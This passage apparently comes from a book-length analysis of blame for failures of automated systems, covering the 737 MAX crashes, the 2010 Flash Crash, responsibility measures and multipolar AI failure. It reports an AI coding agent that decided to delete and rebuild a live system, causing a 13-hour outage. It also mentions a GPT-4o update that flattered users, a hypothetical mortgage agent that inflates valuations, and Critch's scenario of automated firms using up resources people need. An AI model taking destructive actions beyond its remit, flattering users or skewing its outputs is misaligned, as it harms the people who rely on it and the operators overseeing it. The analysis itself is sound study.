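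On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults. The replacement read about 21° too high. On that night's flight to Jakarta the stick shaker started at take-off, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the plane was diving. The crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem. The captain then turned off the electric trim with the cut-out switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and left it off for the rest of the flight.

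In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the airspeed, altitude and control-pressure alerts. He did not mention the stabiliser, the cut-out switches or the stick shaker, which he took for a result of the airspeed problem. He also filed a safety report, but outside office hours, so the safety department did not process it until the next day. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, which had nothing to do with the fault, and released the aircraft.

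The plane took off again the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610. The alerts began at take-off, and the first officer took almost four minutes to find and start reading the checklist the captain had asked for. Over the next six minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed the controls to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

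On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive, warning that a bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and telling pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. The directive did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. In December the FAA estimated that, without a software change, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. With one in ten, the same calculation would have given about 150 crashes. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

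On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59° higher than its right. After two MCAS activations the crew used the cut-out switches, as the directive instructed. But they had not fully corrected the stabiliser first, so they still had to pull hard to stay level. The recorder showed two brief electric movements of the stabiliser about half a minute before the crash, which suggests they had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

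### Who blamed the crews, and what changed the explanation

In November 2018, Indonesia's preliminary report described the repeated nose-down movements, and DW reported that it also listed "inadequate airline safety measures" among the contributing factors. In April 2019, after the second crash, Ethiopia's transport minister said the crew had followed the manufacturer's procedures. Later that month, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed those procedures. In May, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation.

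The second crash, at an African airline four months later, made Lion Air's failings, including its maintenance, a much weaker explanation. The two airlines had different pilots and mechanics, and the sensors had failed in different ways, but the aircraft had the same software and their flight recorders showed the same pattern of nose-down movements.

In a September 2019 report, the NTSB explained how competent pilots could fail to respond as Boeing expected. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. In a 2020 report, the House committee's Democratic majority blamed the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and weak FAA oversight. Republicans on the committee called that report "partisan", according to Airline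 Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The dispute continued in December 2022, when Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash of Flight 302 to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, took the unusual step of publishing their own comments. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but said that the crew's handling of the emergency and the airline's failure to prepare them also contributed. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes the BEA as writing that "the crew's inadequate actions" had played a role, particularly before MCAS first activated. The NTSB also thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian report blamed an electrical fault.

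The United States built the aircraft, France part-owned the maker of its engines, and Ethiopia's government owned the airline, so none of the three was a disinterested party.

### The case against the crews and mechanics

There is good evidence that crews and mechanics contributed to the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's design alone would not have caused the accident.

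The engineer in Denpasar said that the replacement sensor had passed its installation test, but he did not record the readings. The photographs he provided as proof showed a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing later ran the same test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, the sensor failed, so a proper test in Denpasar should have caught the fault. A complete log entry by the captain that night would also have given the next crew and the engineer in Jakarta a much better chance. The training records of Flight 610's first officer already showed trouble with checklists and aircraft handling.

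The flight on 28 October comes close to a swap test on the pilots, because a different crew landed the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. But that crew had help from a third pilot, and the captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure. They still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to do what Boeing had assumed would take seconds.

A better response from the Flight 610 crew might have saved the plane, so the crew's actions were a cause of the crash, but not the main one. A different crew would have helped on one flight, whereas a version of MCAS that compared both sensors would have prevented the nose-down movements on all three. Boeing could also foresee that some crews would be tired, inexperienced or confused. The NTSB notes that experts generally expect designers to limit the consequences of human error, so it was a mistake to make safety depend on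 a perfect response from the crew.

This makes the 737 MAX a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Muilenburg and Graves shifted attention to the pilots, even though Boeing had told airlines about MCAS only after the first crash. But official investigators identified the software's role early, and the public stopped regarding the technology as faultless. Elish's concept can also mislead if people use it to dismiss every criticism of an operator. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted by AviationPros, warned that ignoring other factors in the Ethiopian crash meant missing important safety lessons.

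### How much Boeing's secrecy explains

The Lion Air crews and mechanics could not identify the fault largely because Boeing had withheld information. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The group then left MCAS out of its training report, and the manuals also omitted it. Under the truthful-components test, this counts as concealment because an honest answer to the FAA would have revealed the change.

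According to the House committee, Boeing also failed to tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had a financial motive for keeping MCAS inconspicuous because it had promised airlines that their pilots would need no simulator training.

Complexity and structural secrecy also contributed, mostly during certification. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was not adequately aware of how MCAS worked and had limited involvement in overseeing it. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

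Nine days after the first crash, the FAA could describe how a bad sensor led to repeated nose-down movements. The fault was legible to the people who could ground the MAX, but they chose to rely on pilots in the meantime. That choice, rather than secrecy or complexity, explains why the aircraft was still flying in March 2019. Boeing's secrecy had an indirect effect, because the 2012 test it withheld might have made the FAA doubt that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

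The courts never settled how much the deception mattered. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but deferred the case under the 2021 agreement. They charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement, but in May 2025 it agreed not to prosecute. In return, Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for a victims' fund, as Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026) reports.

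Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, saying he had no authority to reject the deal even though it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against the victims' families in March 2026, and in May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

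### An outage at Amazon

The same question arises with AI agents, as in a dispute over a much less harmful failure. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the agent decided it was best to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a senior AWS employee as saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

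Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The company argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage involving its AI tools. But it still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

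The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. An agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it permission, but having permission does not force it to do so. If both accounts are accurate, either tighter permissions or a better choice by the agent would have prevented the outage. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but its argument leaves out how often people and agents would make it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* points out that no person made it in this case. Comparing the rates would require records of what engineers and agents do with the same permissions, and Amazon has not published any.

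Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their account either. In March 2026 a similar dispute arose over separate outages at Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the technology's reputation.

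The AWS engineers fit Elish's concept less well than the pilots do. The engineers apparently chose to use the agent and knew it could act on its own, whereas the Lion Air pilots did not know MCAS existed. Still, "user error" could refer to a decision by whoever set the permissions, a manager who encouraged engineers to use Kiro, or a designer who let it delete things without asking, so the phrase doesn't identify which of them should change what they do.

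### What carries over to AI

MCAS was a fixed program that followed its rules in response to a false sensor reading. It had not learned an aim of its own, so the crashes are evidence about how people attribute failures, not about how AI systems become misaligned.

The difference also affects repairs. Boeing could change the rules so that MCAS activated only if both sensors agreed, acted only once in response to a false reading, and never moved the stabiliser further than pilots could counteract with the control column. A learned agent may have no written rule behind a bad decision. Its developer can restrict what it can do or retrain it, but then has to test whether the behaviour has gone. Engineers could also feed the recorded sensor readings into MCAS and get the same commands every time. Kiro might delete the environment in one run and repair it in the next, so a single rerun would show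 little.

Air crashes also get a kind of scrutiny that software failures usually do not. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent agencies investigate fatal accidents. In the AWS case, the company that made the agent also employed the engineers, held the logs and published the explanation.

The lesson that applies most directly to AI is the danger of assuming that a human will catch the error. In the mortgage example, the vendor might treat loan officers as a safeguard because they can override the agent's valuations. Boeing's experience suggests testing whether officers catch bad valuations when they see everything they would see at work. They may be worse off than the pilots, who at least had alarms, because an inflated valuation looks like any other. If the loans go bad, each file will show that an officer approved the loan. Before blaming the officers, investigators should check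 whether the same pattern appears at other lenders that use the agent, as it did at two airlines that flew the MAX.

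## The 2010 Flash Crash and its disputed cause

Attribution is contested when competent investigators have studied detailed records of an event and still disagree about its cause. A well-studied example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, argued over how much to blame the pilots but agreed on what the software had done. The trading programs in the Flash Crash were not misaligned AI systems, but many of them were reacting to each other faster than any person could follow.

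### Futures and order books

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its price follows the whole stock market, so investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall. In May 2010 each contract was worth a little over $50,000. All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange, run by the Chicago company CME (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2017).

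The exchange's order book lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price. A seller can add an offer to the book and wait, or sell immediately to the highest bidder. Selling immediately uses up the highest bids, so a large immediate sale pushes the price down. A market is liquid if it has enough waiting orders to absorb large trades without much change in price.

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold many contracts. Arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between markets. For example, when E-minis are cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on the stock exchanges, they buy E-minis and sell SPY. This normally keeps the two prices together.

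### The afternoon of 6 May

Rumours that Greece would default had already pushed the S&P 500 down by about 3%. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) reports that the E-mini fell by 5.12%, from 1,113 to 1,056, between 2:40 and 2:45. By 2:45:28 there were bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the E-mini recovered over the next ten minutes or so.

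Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 level.

### One large sale

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report at the end of September 2010. It stressed the 75,000-contract sale. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

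High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They also traded heavily with each other, and in 14 seconds just before the pause they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Such trading could make the fund's program sell faster, because every 10,000 contracts that traders passed among themselves raised its target by 900, even if no lasting buyer had appeared.

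People drew opposite conclusions from the report. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) attributed the crash to "One big, bad trade". On the same day, a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010), wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". A blog post, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, objected that the regulators had not explained the burst of trading. It argued that if high-frequency traders were desperate to get rid of contracts, it was odd that they ended up with 200 more.

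Many people also doubted that the sale was big enough to cause the crash, since it was under 4% of a normal day's E-mini trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva tested this with a formula fitted to about 400,000 orders for individual shares. It predicts that a sale of this size would lower the price by 0.61%, about an eighth of the actual fall. But the fund sold everything in about 20 minutes, whereas two sales of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours. In one of their models, the temporary effect of a sale is proportional to its speed, so selling fifteen times faster would lower the price by about 9%, more than the actual fall. The sale could therefore have been enough, but the estimate depends heavily on a correction for speed that was not derived from the 400,000 orders.

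### How the fast traders behaved

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the volatility on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders using confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded often but kept their holdings small, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders.

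These 16 accounts did about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. During the fall, investors building large short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building large long positions bought. That gap was far larger than any position the high-frequency traders had been willing to hold.

The researchers then measured how the accounts' holdings moved with prices from second to second. This pattern did not change significantly while prices fell, but it did for slower market makers, who also both buy and sell. In slides for an early version, also called *The Flash Crash*, the researchers stated that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash". The published article does not draw causal conclusions from these correlations.

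The 16 accounts could have worsened the crash without changing how they traded. On the days before it, they made about 34% of immediate sales to the highest bidder, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before a price drop. In a calm market, new bids soon replace the ones these sales use up, but when few buyers are left, the same selling could speed up a fall. The records covered only completed trades, so they could not show who had withdrawn bids from the order book.

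Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for signs of trouble before the crash. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into *n* blocks of equal volume *V* and compares the volume started by buyers, *B*, with the volume started by sellers, *S*, in each block:

VPIN = Σ|*B* − *S*| / (*nV*).

VPIN is 0 if buying and selling balance in every block and 1 if all the trading in each block goes one way. One-sided trading can mean that some people know something the market makers don't, which gives the market makers a reason to withdraw. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied in 2014 that VPIN had peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it mostly reflected how heavily people were trading. The two sides could disagree partly because Easley and colleagues estimated buying and selling volume from price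 changes. Even if Easley and colleagues were right, a high VPIN would be evidence that the market was vulnerable but would not identify what set off the fall.

### The seller's own records

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they point to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Once arbitrageurs stopped trading between the E-mini and SPY, the fund could sell only to whoever was still buying in Chicago. They estimate this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen calls the supposed culprit "a victim of the crash".

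They call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen accepts that the true cause is still not understood. The timing is one difficulty. Yueshen describes prices drifting apart across markets just before the crash, but arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, roughly two and a half minutes after the steep fall began. The breakdown therefore better explains why prices fell so far than why they started falling.

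The data company Nanex had concluded that the fund's program never sold immediately to waiting buyers and made most of its sales after the market had reached its low, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). Menkveld and Yueshen found instead that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do sell immediately. But the regulators' figures agree with Nanex's about the timing. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering.

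The price recovered while the selling continued, which is hard to explain if the sale alone drove the price. One explanation, from Kyle and Obizhaeva, is that traders take very rapid selling as a sign that terrible news is coming. When no news arrives, the price can recover before the selling ends.

### Fake orders and a faulty data feed

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to let anyone fill them. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) described the charges as surprising, since the matter had seemed settled. According to the CFTC, Sarao's fake sell orders on 6 May were worth $170 million to over $200 million and for a time made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order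 book. These orders could have lowered prices by making it look as if many people wanted to sell.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this theory with the full order book, including unfilled orders. Sarao usually placed orders for about 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh best prices, where they were unlikely to trade. In a sample of 34 days, adding that many sell orders at those levels predicted a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused it, and noted that the government accused him of the same conduct on many days without a crash.

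An expert for the government had found that such imbalances did affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues' estimate also averages over mostly ordinary days, and the effect could be larger when buyers are scarce. They acknowledge they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to orders far from the market price and helped drive other traders away.

The criminal case did not settle whether Sarao caused the crash, because neither wire fraud nor spoofing required prosecutors to prove it. He pleaded guilty to both in November 2016, and in January 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

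Aldrich and colleagues also identified late trade reports as a possible cause. From 2:42:45, close to the start of the steep fall, some reports of SPY trades made outside the exchanges were delayed, eventually by 90 seconds, so the public data feed jumped back and forth between current and outdated prices. Price gaps of more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second occurred 878 times that day, and at most once on any other day in the sample. Programs may have stopped trading because they could not determine the correct price. But the heavy trading may have caused the delays instead, which would make them a symptom of the crash. The researchers left both possibilities open.

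### What "cause" can mean

Good records can settle whether a program sold immediately. But even with perfect records, people would still disagree about other questions because they use "cause" in different senses. A trigger is the event that sets off a crash. A necessary condition is something without which the crash would not have happened. An amplifier makes a fall larger once it has begun. A market is fragile if any of many different triggers would make it crash.

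A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues helps to separate these. It contains two fast programs and an ordinary trader, who represents everyone else and buys and sells at random. When the price falls quickly, the fast programs sell to every buyer at the best price and then offer to trade at lower prices. They do the reverse when the price rises quickly. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by more than 5% within a minute. The simulation represents the large sale by shifting the ordinary trader's activity from 50% selling to 54%.

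| Ordinary trader's share of turns | Runs that crash without the large sale | Runs that crash with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

At a share of 70%, the sale doubles the number of crashes, so about half of the crashes with it would not have happened without it. At 10%, only about one in eight would not have happened. Whether the sale was necessary for the crash therefore depends on how fragile the market was, and nobody knows which row best describes 6 May. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. The model also assumes that fast programs chase prices, so it can't be evidence that real ones did.

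Most of the accounts can still be partly right. The regulators may have identified the trigger, while the fast traders amplified the fall without changing how they traded, which is consistent with Kirilenko and colleagues' results. The breakdown in arbitrage could have amplified it further, and Sarao's orders may have made the market slightly more fragile. A fragile market also needs a trigger to crash. Aldrich and colleagues point to 9 August 2011, when prices followed a similar path and the exchange handled even more messages, but the market did not crash.

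### The consolidated audit trail

According to Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives*, the crash prompted the SEC to require a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders and trades across the US stock and options markets. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012. The law firm Katten reported that by 2025 the industry had spent more than $500 million on the still-incomplete system. Estimates of its annual running costs range from just under $200 million to $250 million, with the higher figure from Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025).

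In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing these costs but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC then adopted a two-year interim arrangement. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to rescind the 2012 rule, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The database could survive, because the proposal would put it under the SEC's direct control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). As of early December 2026, the SEC had not adopted the proposal.

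A complete audit trail would have helped investigators understand the events in individual shares, such as Accenture's fall to one cent. It would not have covered the E-mini, which is a futures contract. A record of orders also cannot show what would have happened if one of them had not been placed. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts did not have the specifications of the programs trading that day and could not replicate the human traders' strategies. Investigators who had the programs could at least test how each would have responded if the large sale had been slower.

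### Correction without attribution

Regulators began to correct the problem before they could explain it. On 18 May 2010, twelve days after the crash, the SEC and CFTC said they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not rule these out completely. CU Times (2010) reported that they were already planning stronger circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading after large price movements. In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton argued that no single factor was responsible and that markets needed "deep breath mechanisms". In June the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. When the full report came out, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said it reaffirmed the importance of steps the agency had already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor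 (2010).

A later rule also limits the prices at which people can trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) simulates markets containing AI trading agents and models this rule as a band of 5% around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

Such a rule responds to the price movement, so a pause gives buyers time to return whether the trigger was a huge sale, a faulty data feed or a fake order. Regulators still need evidence that pauses work, which is also a question about causes. The E-mini's recovery soon after its five-second pause may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed and rose only when the delayed SPY reports also stopped. If the faulty feed was frightening buyers away, the pause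 may have helped only by letting the feed catch up.

Trading pauses also don't fix the underlying fragility. In a 2012 article published by the CFA Institute, Ananth Madhavan expected the reforms to help but warned that a different catalyst could cause another flash crash. In October 2014, the market for US government bonds, which has its own trading rules, had a similar episode.

It was practical to correct the problem here without knowing its cause because the harm was obvious within minutes and a short pause causes little disruption. OpenAI was in a similar position when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users before finding out which change was to blame. The mortgage agent's bias towards approving loans is harder to correct this way because it raises house prices over years and looks like an ordinary boom. A rule that stopped lending whenever prices rose quickly would block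 many sound loans. Limiting loans to a multiple of the borrower's income would be less disruptive and would contain some of the damage regardless of what was inflating valuations, but the agent would keep inflating them.

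## Blame spread over many parties

Blame diffusion occurs when so many parties contribute to a harm that nobody holds any of them to account and none of them acts to stop it. For example, a regulator can limit mortgage lending without deciding who inflated house prices, but people who lost money will still want someone to pay and may find that nobody has to.

"Blame" can mean several things. A party is causally responsible if its conduct contributed to the harm. Whether it deserves moral blame also depends on what it knew, what it intended and what else it could have done. Legal liability is a duty to pay for the harm, which a law can impose even on someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose an engineer at the mortgage vendor wrote the rule that makes the agent look for a second comparable sale after a low valuation. The engineer is causally responsible for the inflated valuations, but may not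 deserve moral blame if the rule passed every reasonable test. If a court awarded damages, the vendor would normally pay them, not the engineer.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He argued that officials are responsible for their own contributions unless they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance, and that they cannot excuse themselves by saying someone else would have done the same.

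Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which lists many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that engineers treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody answers for them; that people blame the computer; and that software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do.

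The "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004 could arise with only one person involved. He argued that it is fair to hold a maker or operator responsible only for behaviour they can control and roughly predict. They may be unable to do either with a machine that learns from experience, in which case nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

If one person built the mortgage agent, supplied its data and ran it for a single lender, Thompson's problem of many hands would disappear. Some of Nissenbaum's barriers would remain, since the builder could still call the tilt a bug or point to a disclaimer in the contract. Matthias's responsibility gap would remain only if the tilt came from training in a way the builder could not foresee. It would not remain if the tilt came from the scaffold's search rule, which the builder wrote and could have tested.

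Even a learned bias leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias suggests. A builder may not be able to predict which bias a model will learn from old loan files, but can predict that it may learn one. Anyone who releases the agent without comparing its valuations with human appraisals is to blame for skipping that test. The argument for a gap is strongest for faults that no reasonable test would have found.

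### A measure of responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure causal responsibility. An act is decisive if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. A party's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's own act becomes decisive. A party that did not cause the outcome at all scores 0.

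If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, it is 1/501.

Suppose that 11 lenders of equal size in a city use the mortgage agent, and that house prices rise sharply if at least six lenders use it. Each lender's responsibility for the rise is 1/6, because five others would have to give up the agent before one lender's choice mattered. If only six lenders used it, each would have a responsibility of 1. The scores add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

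The vendor's responsibility is 1 in both cases, because it could have prevented the rise on its own by removing the tilt. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives a similar example of two voters who each control a block of votes they cannot split. If one has eight votes and the other three, and both back the winner, only the first is a cause of the victory. The vendor is like a voter who controls all the votes. An analysis that included only the lenders would leave out the vendor's responsibility and make responsibility look widely spread. The definition does not specify which parties to include, and Halpern considers this an advantage because it focuses debate on which model best describes the world.

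The measure also applies to faults in different layers of one system. If the scaffold and the fine-tune each inflate a valuation enough on their own to get a bad loan approved, each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. If the valuation is too high only because the data tool lists the highest prices first and the scaffold reads the first three, each design choice has a responsibility of 1. Both companies are fully responsible in the causal sense, even though each could call its design reasonable.

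Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a lender thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was tilted, and knew that the other ten lenders used it, its blame would be 1/10 × 1/6, or 1/60. The vendor's would be 1/10 if it held the same belief. A critic can instead calculate blame from what the vendor should have believed. If ordinary testing would have revealed the tilt, the vendor's blame rises to nearly 1.

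Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this measure is not a full account of moral blame, because it leaves out intentions and the other options a party had. It also gives a voter in a 100–99 election the same score as someone who casts the only vote, although the first voter might reasonably feel less to blame. The formula is also partly a matter of choice. Halpern suggests that 1/2^*k* might sometimes fit people's intuitions better, which would reduce each lender's score from 1/6 to 1/32. He cites some experimental evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original measure, though later work suggests that people also consider how many ways an act could become decisive.

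### Whether small shares explain inaction

The cost of checking may explain why a lender does nothing, while its low score does not. Suppose each default costs a lender $50,000. A lender with 400 loans loses $100,000 to the two extra defaults. To detect the inflated valuations, it would need about 200 human appraisals at $500 each, which would also cost $100,000. The lender would at best break even, and the check might find nothing. Across a million loans, the extra defaults cost $250 million. If 2,500 such lenders shared one check, each would pay $40. Every lender would then have a good reason to take part, even though its causal responsibility would be unchanged.

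There is some evidence that the presence of other people can itself make someone less likely to act. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear. But if five people each have an independent 31% chance of seeking help, the chance that at least one of them will do so is 84%, about the same as with a single listener.

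A group is therefore more likely to succeed when it needs only one volunteer. A single lender could discover the tilt and publish its findings. But six of the 11 lenders would have to give up the agent to bring prices down. If each had an independent 31% chance of doing so, six or more would do it only about 9% of the time. The 31% is only an illustration, because the experiment involved strangers in an emergency, but it would still be harder to get six companies to act than one.

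Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use their measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for keeping the system running, the system can keep running after several fail. A harm can likewise continue after several of the parties causing it have stopped.

### Harms that continue when the participants change

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry them out. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others continue and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person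 to leave the group.

In Critch's main story, the Production Web, companies automate their work and trade with each other faster and faster, and those that hold back lose business. Eventually the automated companies can supply each other without any people, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. The ending is the same in the versions where managers lose their jobs first, where engineers do, and where banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed.

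According to Critch, either the combined behaviour of many agents or the competitive pressure on all of them could explain this ending. Both explanations can be true, but the first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against harming people, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate.

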